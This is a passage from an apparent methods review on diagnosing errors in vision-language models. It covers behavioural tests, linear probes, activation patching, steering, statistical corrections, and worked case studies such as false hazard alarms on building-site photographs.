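| Follows false text before the question, Hulu-Med 4B | 44.6% | 40.8% | 14.4% |
| Follows false text just before the answer, Hulu-Med 4B | 98.2% | 98.7% | 70.3% |
| Follows false text just before the answer, InternVL3.5 4B | 60.6% | 77.7% | 19.4% |
| Answers "unknown" when the key region is hidden, Hulu-Med 4B | 37.9% | 45.5% | 65.2% |
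| Answers "unknown" when the key region is hidden, InternVL3.5 4B | 22.6% | 16.1% | 32.3% |

The random controls make this stronger evidence than the drop in errors alone. In Hulu-Med 4B, the heads for the two faults also lie in different layers, 12 to 22 for the false text and 31 to 35 for the missing "unknown". So two confident wrong diagnoses can have different internal causes and need different repairs. The selected heads are only part of the cause. When the false sentence came just before the answer, Hulu-Med 4B still followed it 70% of the time without those heads. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the text has a shorter route to the answer from that position.

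These conflicts involve text in the prompt, whereas a blue banana conflicts with something the model learned in training. There is no reason to assume that the same heads are involved in both.

### What a null result permits

If a patch doesn't change the answer, the tester can conclude that replacing those states, at that layer and those positions, with states from that donor rarely changes answers of the kind tested. If none of 50 answers changes, for example, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The result doesn't establish that the model ignores the information.

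Redundancy is one reason that removing one head may leave the answer unchanged even if removing several would change it. When Liu and colleagues restored whole groups of components together, the effect was on average only about a third of the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. This suggests that the components largely carried the same information.

A null result is more informative if the tester also shows that the same patch can change the answer when it should. For the traffic light that a model calls green, a suitable donor is the same photograph with the red lamp made large or bright enough that the model answers "red". Copying all the donor's image tokens into the original run should then change the answer to "red". If it does, the software works and the donor contains what the model needs. The tester can then narrow the patch to the lamp's tokens, and after that to single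 layers or heads, recording both Δ and the printed answer each time. If, over many such pairs, the full patch changes Δ by several logits but a narrower patch leaves it unchanged, the states copied in the narrower patch probably don't carry the difference between the two runs on their own.

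## Combining the methods in one procedure

Each method described so far addresses one question about an error, so a full diagnosis has to use several of them in order. Zhou (November 2026) carried out a full diagnosis of one kind of error in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*. The task is to judge from a photograph of a building site whether an excavator could strike the worker, and the VLM produces far too many false alarms.

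Zhou considers three possible causes. The model may fail to detect the worker or the excavator. It may detect both but not encode how far apart they are. Or it may encode the distance but still answer "hazard" because it has learned to associate workers near machines with danger (a prior override).

### One scene in three versions

Zhou collected 723 site photographs containing both a worker and an excavator. Software removed all the workers from a scene, then made two versions by pasting one of them back either next to the excavator or well away from it, at about the same height in the picture. These versions form a minimal pair that differs only in the worker's position. The scene without a worker is a third version.

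A manual check rejected 420 of the first 500 edited pairs, 315 of them because the worker was too small to identify. After enlarging these workers and checking again, Zhou had a final set of 355 pairs, although the counts given for the two rounds (80 and 271) add up to 351. Two open models then had to answer HAZARD or SAFE.

| Version of the scene | Qwen2.5-VL-7B answers HAZARD | InternVL3.5-8B answers HAZARD |
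|---|---|---|
| No worker | 11.0% | 100% |
| Worker far from the excavator | 76.1% | 100% |
| Worker near the excavator | 84.8% | 100% |

The worker's position did affect the models' scores. The near version got a higher hazard score than the far one in 79% of the pairs for Qwen and 73% for InternVL, but the difference was usually too small to change the answer. To compare the effect of position with the effect of presence, Zhou used the score m, the logit of "HAZARD" minus the logit of "SAFE", and calculated

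C = m(far) − m(no worker)

R = m(near) − m(far)

For Qwen, C was 1.48 and R was 0.62. Adding a worker at a safe distance therefore raised the score 2.4 times as much as moving that worker into danger. For InternVL, C was 3.26 and R was 1.03, a ratio of 3.2.

Zhou concludes that the combination of worker and excavator drives the false alarms in both models. This fits Qwen, which usually answers SAFE unless the picture shows a worker. It fits InternVL less well, because InternVL's score favoured HAZARD by 4.77 even with no worker in the picture, and it answered HAZARD for 52% of ordinary photographs that showed a worker but no excavator. A general lean towards "hazard" would explain both results better. Zhou blanked out words of the prompt but never reworded the question, so the study can't show whether the lean is towards the word HAZARD or towards judging scenes dangerous. Asking "Is the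 worker at a safe distance?" would help separate the two.

### Probing for the worker and the distance

Linear probes detected the worker with an AUC of 1.000 after Qwen's connector and the excavator with an AUC of 0.999 in its vision encoder. These scores are less convincing than they look because a probe could have learned to recognise which collection a photograph came from. Every edited pair contains both objects, so Zhou trained the probes on 194 other photographs, and those without a worker apparently came from a different collection than those with one. When asked directly whether a worker was visible, Qwen correctly answered yes for only 54.6% of the far images.

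Zhou also trained a probe on each layer to distinguish near from far, averaging the hidden states over all tokens and keeping both images of a pair in the same fold. The best layer gave an AUC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL, compared with 0.68 and 0.63 for the models' own hazard scores.

The far position may have given this probe a shortcut. Zhou's software initially picked the spot furthest from the excavator, which will often be near the edge of the picture. A probe could use the worker's distance from the edge without relating the worker to the machine.

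The results on 140 unedited photographs add to this doubt. All of them showed a worker and an excavator, and half showed a violation of the distance rule. Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe scenes. The distance probe scored 0.52, about chance. Either the probe had learned something specific to the edited pictures, or Qwen doesn't encode the distance well in real, cluttered scenes.

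Zhou also used the probes to sort Qwen's 263 false alarms on the edited pairs by the earliest stage at which the evidence failed. This put 22 in perception, 47 in the distance relation and the other 194 in later stages. The breakdown depends heavily on how accurate the probes are. If a model printed HAZARD for every picture regardless of its content, and the distance probe was right about 75% of the time, about three quarters of the model's false alarms would also land in the later stages.

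### Looking for a component to repair

Of Qwen's 784 attention heads, 419 attended to the image differently in near and far scenes. Removing the eight strongest reduced the gap between near and far scores by about 11%, while removing eight control heads hardly changed it. But the far scenes' scores stayed the same, so these heads carry some information about distance without causing the false alarms. Swapping the last token's hidden state at layer 26 between the near and far images reversed the gap, as expected for a patch so close to the output.

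Zhou then searched for heads or neurons that cause the false alarms, using criteria fixed in advance. Removing a component had to raise the share of far scenes correctly cleared by at least 5 percentage points, lower the share of real hazards detected by at most 2 points, have a larger effect than 95% of random groups, and work in at least four of five folds. No component met all four criteria.

Removing the heads found by an earlier search cleared 14.9 points more of the far scenes, which looked like a success, but it also lost 10.1 points of the real hazards. Zhou showed that requiring a higher score before answering HAZARD gives the same trade-off. Other studies of false alarms should also compare their results with those from a higher threshold, because anything that lowers all the scores will remove some false alarms.

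One repair worked better in Qwen than moving the threshold. Zhou steered the model's last hidden state away from "hazard" only when the distance probe indicated that the worker was far away. Qwen then cleared 57.5% of the far scenes and caught 77.5% of the hazards, whereas a threshold that catches as many hazards clears only 35.5%. However, the repair feeds the model the output of a probe trained on labelled pairs, and the probe alone had a balanced accuracy (the average of the two rates) of 74.6%, compared with 67.5% for the steered model. The repair therefore confirms that the probe's output is useful, but doesn't show that Qwen had been overriding the same information. In InternVL, steering changed no answers.

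For the edited pictures, the evidence suggests that Qwen's fault occurs after encoding and that InternVL has a general bias towards answering "hazard". The cause is still unknown for real photographs, so the results don't fully support Zhou's claim that better visual recognition is unlikely to help.

### Ruling out explanations before opening the model

In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer*, Dai, Wang and Xie (2026) used behavioural tests to check both reading and selection before they turned to probes. Their models saw up to eight cards, each listing an item's attributes, such as cost, weight and colour, and had to choose the one set of items that met every constraint. Qwen2.5-VL-3B read every field on every card correctly in 362 of 400 eight-card grids. It chose the valid set in only 5.8% of those grids, not far above the 1.8% expected from picking three cards at random.

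Finding the right cards wasn't the main obstacle either. When the prompt described the three target items, the 7-billion-parameter version found them in 97.5% of the grids, compared with 12.25% when it had to work out the set itself. By the same logic as in CADET, these two results leave combining the constraints as the most likely source of most errors.

Dai and colleagues included a useful control in their patching experiment. They made one wrong card look tempting and kept the cases where this turned a correct answer into an error. They then copied hidden states from either the matching original run or an unrelated run that the model had also answered correctly. With four cards, copying the states for the whole prompt at the first layer from the matching run repaired 96% of 99 errors in the 3-billion-parameter model. Copying from an unrelated run repaired none, so not just any disturbance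 would have fixed the answer. However, as in the blue banana experiments, copying every token amounts to swapping the picture, so the result doesn't locate the fault. The researchers therefore don't claim that the model had already represented the full solution or that one layer causes the failure.

### Sorting errors with a tree of tests

Zhou's diagnosis took a purpose-built set of images for one kind of error. Vo and colleagues proposed a more general design in July 2026, for questions that need both recognition and knowledge, such as where a photographed moth lives. A series of behavioural tests assigns each question to success or to one of four kinds of failure:

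1. The model has to say yes to the correct name of the thing in the picture and no to three wrong names of the same type. If it doesn't, the outcome is "unknown entity". A model that guesses at random would pass once in 16 tries.
2. If it passes, the researchers blur, compress and add noise to a copy of the picture until the model no longer recognises the thing. That copy becomes an example of "visual-evidence failure".
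3. The model answers the original question about the clear picture. A correct answer is a "success".
4. If the answer is wrong, the question is asked again with the name included. A correct answer now means "unrecallable fact" and a wrong one "unknown fact".

The researchers began with 10,700 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They removed yes/no questions and any question that at least one of their four models answered correctly when shown a white image, which left 6,979. The models were Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.2 11B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Excluding artificially degraded pictures, "unknown fact" was usually the most common outcome, at 51% to 64% of the questions about plants and animals and about 37% of the others. The filter removed easily guessed questions, so these shares don't estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use.

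The tests take several queries per question and require knowing the correct answer. Vo and colleagues therefore trained a probe for each branch of the tree to predict the test result from the model's hidden states before it writes anything. They scored the probes by the area under the precision-recall curve, where random guessing scores about the percentage of positive cases rather than 50.

| Decision | Hidden states used | Best probe, average of four models | Reported chance level |
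|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise the entity? | Last image token | 86.7 | 74.5 |
| Is the entity unknown or the picture degraded? | Last image token | 97.0 | 31.4 |
| Will the answer be correct? | Last eight prompt tokens | 62.7 | 29.6 |
| Is the fact unknown or unrecallable? | Last eight prompt tokens | 53.5 | 49.8 |

The probe scored 97.0 on an easy task, telling clear pictures from blurred and noisy ones. Predicting correct answers is more useful, since it scores about twice the chance level, but the score depends on the subject. Probes trained on celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings scored 51.9 on plants and animals.

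Vo and colleagues describe the signal for the last decision as weak, and it is weak relative to their reported chance level. But that level seems too high. Unknown facts far outnumbered unrecallable ones, so guessing should score well below 50 if unrecallable facts are the positive class. For the decision about degraded pictures, the reported chance level is 31.4, but it should be near 50 because the researchers made the two classes equal in size. If the two levels have been swapped, the probe for unrecallable facts is clearly better than guessing.

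The researchers then used the predicted outcome to choose a repair. GPT-5 restored degraded pictures, named unknown entities, rewrote questions to include the name the model had given, or supplied up to three relevant facts. The original model then answered again. Accuracy rose by 30.8 to 39.3 percentage points. For Qwen3-VL-8B on plants and animals, it rose from 6.3% to 45.6%.

Most of that gain can't be credited to the diagnosis, because in most settings the largest part came from the "unknown fact" branch, where GPT-5 supplies facts that may contain the answer. The experiment did not test giving every question the same facts or choosing repairs at random, either of which would show how much the routing adds. Vo and colleagues present it as a proof of concept.

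They also caution that an "unknown fact" may still be in the model's weights, and that the label can also apply when a model recognises a moth only well enough to pass the yes/no test. The probes learn to predict the results of these tests, so even a perfect probe would reproduce every mistake in them. Zhang's error classes for yes/no questions have the same limitation.

### Testing a hypothesis before repairing

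*EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) automated more of the process. An AI agent runs a set of measurements on each question, such as whether the answer changes when the question is reworded or the image is removed. It then looks for signals that correlate with errors, rather than starting from a fixed list of faults. For open models, it can also use attention and hidden states.

The agent then writes one to three hypotheses. Each must state the proposed mechanism, the cases it applies to, the direction and minimum size of the expected effect, and the test that will decide whether the hypothesis holds. The system freezes this text before running the test, and the verdict is "supported", "refuted" or "inconclusive".

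Repairs come in four tiers: changing the prompt, adding steps or tools around the model, intervening on its internal values, and retraining it. The system starts with the lowest tier and accepts a repair only if

diagnosis supported, gain > δ, harm ≤ ρ, and tier ≤ L

where δ is the minimum gain on the affected questions, ρ is the most damage it may do elsewhere and L is the highest tier allowed. Retraining also needs a person's approval. The gain has to appear on questions that played no part in choosing the repair.

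Two cases with the small model Gemma 4 E2B show how this works. On ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about charts, the agent took 26 measurements and passed nine signals on for screening. Only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The hypotheses based on that signal concerned calculation errors and inconsistent answers, and the system marked them as supported. In the repair, the model transcribed the chart and then zoomed in to refine the transcription. Accuracy on held-out questions rose from 49.2% to 79.7%, with 45 wrong answers corrected and 6 correct answers made wrong.

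On MMAU, an audio benchmark, two hypotheses were inconclusive and the data refuted a third, that the model was following a language habit. The system still tried a repair, in which the model checks its answer before giving it. This corrected 30 wrong answers and made 8 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 43.0% to 60.2%. Liu and colleagues report the improvement but describe its mechanism as unknown.

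Both gains are far too large to be luck. If a repair had no real effect, each changed answer would be as likely to go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. With f answers fixed and b broken, and b the smaller number, the two-sided probability of a result at least this lopsided is

p = 2 × Σ C(f + b, i) / 2^(f+b), summed over i = 0, …, b

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of n. This gives about 0.00000002 for ChartQA and 0.0005 for MMAU. The second repair clearly works, although none of its proposed explanations had support.

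Accuracy improved in 10 of the 12 combinations of three visual benchmarks and four models, and the average gain across all 12 was 7.6 points. This average doesn't separate repairs with a supported diagnosis from repairs without one.

The hypothesis tests are weaker than the repair tests because, in these experiments, EvalRx tested its hypotheses on the same questions that had suggested them. Freezing the text of a hypothesis stops the agent from adjusting it after the test, but the agent has already seen the pattern in the data before the text is frozen. Liu and colleagues explain that held-out sets contained too few examples of each failure and that, in pilot runs, testing on them limited the number of supported mechanisms. The ChartQA signal is probably real, since its p-value of 0.00000097 would survive any reasonable correction for 26 measurements, but the explanation for it still lacks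 an independent test.

### How much a successful repair proves

A repair can work for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. For example, transcribing a chart and zooming in would help a model whether it misreads labels, skips steps, or miscalculates because it loses track of the numbers.

*Doctor-RAG* gives an idea of how weak the evidence is. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) diagnoses and repairs systems that answer questions by searching documents. When the diagnosis matched the reference label, 22.1% of the repairs worked, and when it didn't, 10.5% still worked. Overall, 81.3% of the diagnoses were correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a diagnosis is correct after its repair has worked is

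0.813 × 0.221 / (0.813 × 0.221 + 0.187 × 0.105) ≈ 0.90

A successful repair therefore raises confidence in the diagnosis from 81% to 90%. If confidence had started at 50%, the repair would have raised it to 68%. These figures come from text systems and may differ for VLMs.

A failed repair is also weak evidence against a diagnosis. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examined language models that get plus and minus signs wrong in mathematics. Several layers wrote the sign, so the layers that an edit missed compensated for the change. The researchers had located the signal correctly but couldn't reliably control it.

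It is also unclear whether diagnosing first leads to better repairs. Liu and colleagues leave to future work a comparison with direct repair search using the same agent and computing budget. *Diagnosis Before Recovery* (2026) made this comparison for text agents carrying out household tasks. The search succeeded on 99.25% of test tasks with diagnosis and 98.51% without it, which correspond to 133 and 132 of 134 tasks. Because the search without diagnosis already succeeded on nearly every task, the test had little room to show a benefit. In *RESKILL* (2026), also about text agents, direct repair often kept up with diagnosis-based repair for the first one or two attempts, then tended to level off because it kept little record of which explanations had already failed. If that holds for VLMs, a developer could reasonably try a quick fix first and start a full diagnosis if it doesn't work.

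### An order of steps

The procedure below starts with the tests that take the least effort and uses internal methods only for explanations that those tests can't separate. It needs three sets of examples. The tester explores freely on the first, tests fixed hypotheses on the second and uses the third only once, to test the final repair.

| Step | Data | Result that changes the plan |
|---|---|---|
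| 1. Check the answer key, reword the question, shuffle the options and remove the image | Exploration | The error disappears, or the answer is the same without the image |
| 2. Change only the relevant detail, then remove the object altogether | Exploration | The answer follows the detail, so the fault is elsewhere |
| 3. Ask for each intermediate fact, then supply it | Exploration | Supplying one fact repairs most errors, so that step needs attention first |
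| 4. Write down the remaining explanations and a result that would count against each | None | Two explanations predict the same results, so a new test is needed |
| 5. Train probes, with shuffled labels and a random-weights model as controls | Train on exploration, score on verification | The probe does no better than its controls |
| 6. Patch or steer, with a donor that carries the right answer and an unrelated donor as a control | Choose layers on exploration, test on verification | Even the full patch doesn't change the answer |
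| 7. Compare the repair with the unchanged model and with a placebo | Choose on exploration, test on confirmation | The placebo works as well |

Attention maps are useful in steps 2 and 3 for choosing which regions to cover or edit. Mann and colleagues found that a map's sharpness is a very poor indicator of whether an answer is right, so it shouldn't be the only evidence for any conclusion.

The placebo in step 7 is a change of similar size that doesn't address the diagnosed fault. *AskALCF* (2026) shows why a placebo is needed. Its developers rewrote the prompt of a support assistant for supercomputer users because it asked too many follow-up questions. The assistant's behaviour also changed on a control set of questions, so they couldn't tell whether the new instruction had caused the change or whether any new prompt would have. If the repair is a prompt that tells the model to transcribe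 a chart, the placebo could be an equally long prompt that tells it to describe the chart's style.

A repair also has to produce the right answer. If the model stops calling the red light green and calls it amber, it is still wrong. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) also requires that correct answers stay correct and that the whole confidence interval, not just the best estimate, meet the target. One of its interventions, on the small language model Phi-3.5-mini, made 52 of 264 previously correct decisions wrong.

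### Splitting the data

For example, a tester with 600 pairs of traffic-light pictures could use 300 pairs for exploration, 150 for verification and 150 for confirmation. Both pictures of a pair belong in the same set. The tester has to make every choice that affects a result, such as the layer, the steering strength or the probe's threshold, using only the exploration set.

The confirmation set has to be large enough for the repair to change at least six answers. If six answers go from wrong to right and none go from right to wrong, the formula above gives p = 0.03. With five, it gives p = 0.06, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

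When there isn't enough data for three sets, cross-validation can replace the first two. The tester fits probes and chooses layers on four fifths of the pairs, tests on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been used for testing, as Zhou did. This only works for choices that the tester can repeat automatically in every round. A hypothesis that someone thought of after looking at all the pairs needs to be tested on new data, and until then the tester should report the diagnosis as exploratory.

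### Correcting for many tests

The more layers, heads and signals a tester checks, the more of them will look important by chance. If none of Qwen's 784 heads responded to the worker's position, an uncorrected significance threshold of 0.05 would still flag about 39 of them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The paper reports a similar experiment on a language model with random weights. Some of the model's hidden-state directions correlated with whether a film review was positive, and a probe predicted the review's sentiment better than chance.

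The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which both Zhou and EvalRx use, limits the expected share of false findings. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

p_k ≤ (k / m) × q

and accepts the first k results. If q is 0.05, on average at most about 5% of the accepted results will be false. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.002, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three pass. The fourth fails, although it would have counted as significant on its own. All the tests that the tester ran have to go into m, including those that led nowhere.

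For probes, the p-value can come from retraining with shuffled labels. With B shuffled runs, it is

p = (1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

so it can never be smaller than 1/(B + 1). *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that 20 runs are enough to get below 0.05. That is true for a single test. If only one of 20 layers contains a signal, its p-value has to be at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025, which takes at least 399 shuffled runs.

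Correction removes lucky results but not shortcuts in the images, such as the worker's distance from the edge of the picture.

### When to stop and when to report "undetermined"

A tester can stop diagnosing once the remaining explanations all lead to the same repair. For example, the lamp may be too small for the encoder in some pictures and lost in the connector in others. If a higher resolution fixes both problems, it isn't worth probing to tell them apart. The tester should decide in advance how many repairs to try, because each additional repair tested on the confirmation set makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If a repair fails on that set, the next one needs new examples.

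"Undetermined" is the right verdict when the tests that should separate two explanations fail their controls or disagree with each other. For example, a probe may succeed on edited pictures but fail on real ones. A patch may leave the answer unchanged when the tester hasn't shown that any patch can change it. An effect may be clear in the exploration set but absent in the verification set. In such cases, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of picking one.

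The report should also name the test that would decide between the competing explanations. For Qwen's false alarms on real building sites, it could state that the error is well established, that Qwen may either fail to encode the distance or encode it and override it, and that the next step is to train the distance probe on real photographs with several workers in view.

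## Which faults each method can and cannot find

The table compares nine faults with five groups of methods. "Detects" means that a positive result, with its controls, singles out the fault. "Suggests" means that a positive result makes the fault more likely but also fits at least one other fault. "Misses" means that the method gives little evidence about the fault. A negative result doesn't rule a fault out, even in cells marked "Detects".

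Behavioural tests here are the blank-image test, rewording and minimal pairs. Supplied steps are correct intermediate answers or names given in the prompt. The probe column includes the logit lens. Interventions are ablation, patching and steering.

| Fault | Behavioural tests | Supplied steps | Probes | Attention maps and attribution | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests | Misses | Suggests |
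| Lost at the connector | Suggests | Suggests | Detects | Misses | Suggests |
| Encoded but unused | Detects | Suggests | Detects | Suggests | Detects |
| Prior override | Suggests | Misses | Suggests | Misses | Detects |
| Wrong region | Detects | Suggests | Suggests | Detects | Detects |
| Missing fact | Misses | Suggests | Suggests | Misses | Misses |
| Fact not reached from the image | Misses | Detects | Suggests | Misses | Suggests |
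| Earlier step wrong | Suggests | Detects | Suggests | Suggests | Suggests |
| Right answer from text alone | Detects | Misses | Misses | Misses | Detects |

### The less obvious cells

No method can prove that information is missing, because a probe that fails to find it may be too weak, as happened with the coloured blocks. The strongest evidence is finding that the encoder gives the same vectors for two pictures with different correct answers.

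A loss at the connector is easier to establish. If a probe works before the connector and fails after it, with the same pictures and labels, the labels can't be the cause. The tester should still try a non-linear probe after the connector, because the connector may have changed the form of the information without removing it.

The same comparison can also show that the connector is not at fault. In *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-32B had to report which numbered dot a line segment pointed to. Linear probes recovered the line's angle with an average error of 2.23° before the connector and 2.43° after it, so the connector lost almost none of the angle information. The model's answers were off by 4.22 dots on one question and 5.60 on another, compared with 0.71 for a linear readout. Sixty-eight images is a small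 set for training probes, but this limitation applied to both probes. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) reports a similar result for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which judges the slant of textured surfaces badly. A probe after the connector classified the surfaces' curvature correctly 96% of the time.

Behavioural tests can detect information that a model has but fails to use, but only if another task brings it out, as with the edited pig. Probes detect it by finding the correct answer in the hidden states behind a wrong one. They can't show whether a prior overrode the information or the model failed to use it for another reason. To distinguish these cases, the tester needs an intervention such as the steering that repaired some of the blue banana errors.

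Some models are more sensitive to interventions than others. When Mann and colleagues ablated the five neurons that mattered most to their probe in LLaVA-1.5, accuracy at identifying objects fell by 8.3 points. Removing about half of the hidden state at the most informative layer of PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL lowered accuracy by at most 1 point. In those two models, an unchanged answer after a small ablation is therefore weaker evidence that the model doesn't use what was removed.

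Adding the entity's name to the prompt detects facts that the model has stored but can't retrieve from the picture. Patching results are harder to interpret. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) copied visual tokens from early layers of Qwen2-VL-2B into its final layers, and the output hardly changed. The paper infers that visual tokens are already fully processed when they enter the language model, but the result would be the same if the final layers no longer used visual tokens. Copying in tokens from a different picture would help distinguish these explanations, because if the output still didn't change, the final layers weren't using them.

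### A case where the logit lens and patching disagree

In Zhang's study of yes/no errors about objects, the logit lens usually showed the correct answer in the middle layers, but patching almost never repaired the errors. The donors used for patching carried the wrong answer, so it is still unclear whether the models encoded the object or their middle layers favoured "yes".

The lens test was also lenient, because the correct answer had to rank first in only one of 12 to 21 layers, depending on the model. If the top-ranked word alternates between "yes" and "no" from layer to layer, the test succeeds whichever answer is correct.

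A minimal pair can decide between the explanations. The tester shows the same scene with and without the object and calculates, at a layer chosen in advance,

D = m(with object) − m(without object)

where m is the lens score for "yes" minus the score for "no". Suppose m is 2.0 with the object and 1.9 without it. The lens favours "yes" both times, but D is only 0.1, so the "yes" carries almost no information about the object. If m is 2.0 and −1.5, D is 3.5 and the layer clearly distinguishes the scenes. If D is large across many of the failed questions, the next step is to patch from a donor that carries the right answer.

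### A case where two patching designs disagree

*Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested whether the text tokens of Qwen3-VL-4B carry the visual answer. Copying text-token states between two versions of a picture restored almost none of the correct answers on some tasks. When the researchers copied the text tokens' states at every layer, the model answered correctly at least 81% of the time on natural pictures and 100% on synthetic ones, including on tasks where the first design had failed.

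Both results may come from how the experiments were designed, as in the blue banana experiments. If the first experiment patches one layer at a time, later layers can still get the answer from the image tokens. If the second includes the last token at the last layer, the model must repeat its original first word.

Blocking attention would be a better test. The tester leaves all states as they are and, from a chosen layer onwards, stops every token after the image from attending to it. If the answer stays the same when blocking starts at layer 20 but changes when it starts at layer 10, the text tokens received the image information needed for the answer between those layers. Blocking attention to an equal number of other tokens would be a control.

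### Speech models

Many speech models also consist of an encoder, a connector and a language model, so most of these methods apply to them too. In *Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding*, Billa (2026) trained linear probes at four points in two speech models and three VLMs, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At the last layer of the speech model Ultravox, a probe identified the speaker 22 times as often as chance.

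Emotion is a more direct test because Billa also measured the accuracy of the model's own answers. The table compares it with a probe's accuracy, before and after fine-tuning the language model to name emotions. Guessing among the six emotions would be right 16.7% of the time.

| Ultravox | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Model's own answers | 17.3% | 61.8% |

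The model answered at chance level, while a probe could extract the emotion more than half the time. Fine-tuning left the encoder and connector unchanged and raised the model's accuracy by 44.5 points but the probe's by only 7.5, so most of the gain came from the model learning to use information that was already present.

Billa's explanation is that a language model trained mainly on text can use only the directions in its hidden states along which text varies. For each direction k in the connector's output, Billa calculates

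ρ_k = (variance of text along k) / (variance of speech along k)

and treats directions with a ρ below 0.5 as specific to speech. In the other speech model, Qwen2-Audio, removing five such directions took away 97.6% of the variance but slightly improved the model's predictions, lowering the loss by 0.1%. Removing five text-like directions, with only 1.8% of the variance, raised the loss by 1.0%.

This shows that the model can predict text without the speech-specific directions, which is unsurprising if the text doesn't depend on the speaker's voice, but the model might still be able to use them for another question. The evidence that the model doesn't use speaker identity is weaker than the evidence for emotion, because Billa doesn't report the model's own answers about who is speaking.

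### Robot models

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. It can appear to follow instructions while inferring the task from the images alone, much as a VLM can answer a question from its wording without using the picture.

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations of ten tasks. They altered the instruction, patched states between the original and altered runs, and measured how much the predicted movement differed from the recorded one.

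Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had the largest estimated effect in the early layers of both models. In GR00T, replacing an object's name with the name of something absent from the scene had almost the same effect as replacing it with a synonym. A model that relied on the noun should react very differently to these two changes. Wulff and Cangelosi conclude that language influences the models' movements, but note that their tests don't show whether the models interpret it correctly.

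They also cite earlier work by Grant and colleagues, who found that such models rely almost entirely on vision. When the instruction was empty, visual activations alone restored nearly the same behaviour. The findings are compatible, because an instruction can alter the internal computation without changing whether the robot completes the task. With only ten tasks, the model may also be able to infer the task from the scene. A better test would use one scene in which two tasks are possible, change only the instruction, and let the robot act.

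The study also tested a common shortcut. Exact patching needs a new run for every layer and position, so Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects with attribution patching:

effect ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∇M

Here, a is the component's output in each run, M is the error in the predicted movement, and ∇M is its gradient in the corrupted run. The estimates correlated strongly with exact patching in GR00T (0.946) but hardly at all in π0.5 (0.089). For reversed directions in π0.5, the estimate had the wrong sign. Anyone who uses the shortcut on a new model should check several layers with exact patching.

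### Agents that act over many steps

An agent can misread a picture early in a task and fail much later. *Fine-MFA* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that misread grade B as grade A at step 26 while filling in a reimbursement form. It then applied a 100% allowance instead of 80% at step 75 and entered too large an amount at step 83. To diagnose this failure, the tester has to find the first error that mattered and trace its consequences.

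Zhao and colleagues collected 270 failed runs, 163 by agents in simulated physical environments (median length 11 steps) and 107 by agents using computers (median length 167 steps). Two people annotated each run, and five AI models then tried to diagnose it, with and without tools for searching the record. The best combination, GPT-5.6 Sol with OpenAI's Codex tools, scored 45.51 out of 100.

| Part of the diagnosis | Best combination's score |
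|---|---|
| Locating the first consequential error | 39.26 |
| Classifying the error | 35.56 |
| Citing evidence | 75.71 |
| Tracing how the error spread | 40.57 |

The tracing score overstates how well a model can trace a failure. It gives a weight of 0.4 to identifying the right events, 0.2 to linking them correctly and 0.4 to plausibility, meaning whether the record supports the explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15.04, 2.91 and 84.92 respectively, so about 34 of its 40.57 points came from plausibility, which it also helped to judge. It could evidently write an explanation that the record supported without reconstructing the sequence of events.

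Removing all images lowered the classification score by 6.73 points on runs where the diagnosis needed visual evidence and raised it by 0.40 on the others. Text logs alone are therefore not enough to diagnose many visual errors.

The researchers also gave agents the correct diagnosis and let them resume just before the error. On the runs that needed visual evidence, adding the evidence and the chain of consequences to a basic diagnosis raised the success rate from 32.83% to 35.31%, or 18 more successes in 725 attempts. This result compares two kinds of diagnosis, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with none. One agent chose a plate instead of a plum, received a correct diagnosis of that error, and moved the plate again.

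*DeFA* (2026), a method that traces dependencies between an agent's steps, identified the faulty step more accurately than seven other methods on 100 runs with images or video. Its result for identifying the responsible agent comes from only 17 of those runs.

### What an interface still allows

With a commercial model, a tester can usually only run behavioural tests and supply steps. Hu and colleagues' study of leading models, for instance, used only inputs and outputs. According to the table, running behavioural tests and supplying steps can find five of the nine faults.

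*Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (2026) tested nine models on minimal pairs through their providers' interfaces. The paper measures both false findings on erased images and missed findings on the originals, because a model that always answers "no" would produce no false findings. Since a model might respond to traces left by editing, the researchers also tested a small model of their own with editing tools absent from its training and with unedited pairs of colonoscopy images from the same patients.

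Testers can use a model's explanation to choose what to edit in a picture. *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) uses software to alter the details a model cites, then checks whether its answer and explanation change. On 120 questions, many explanations didn't match the models' behaviour. But an unchanged answer doesn't prove that an explanation is false, because the picture may contain other evidence for the same answer.

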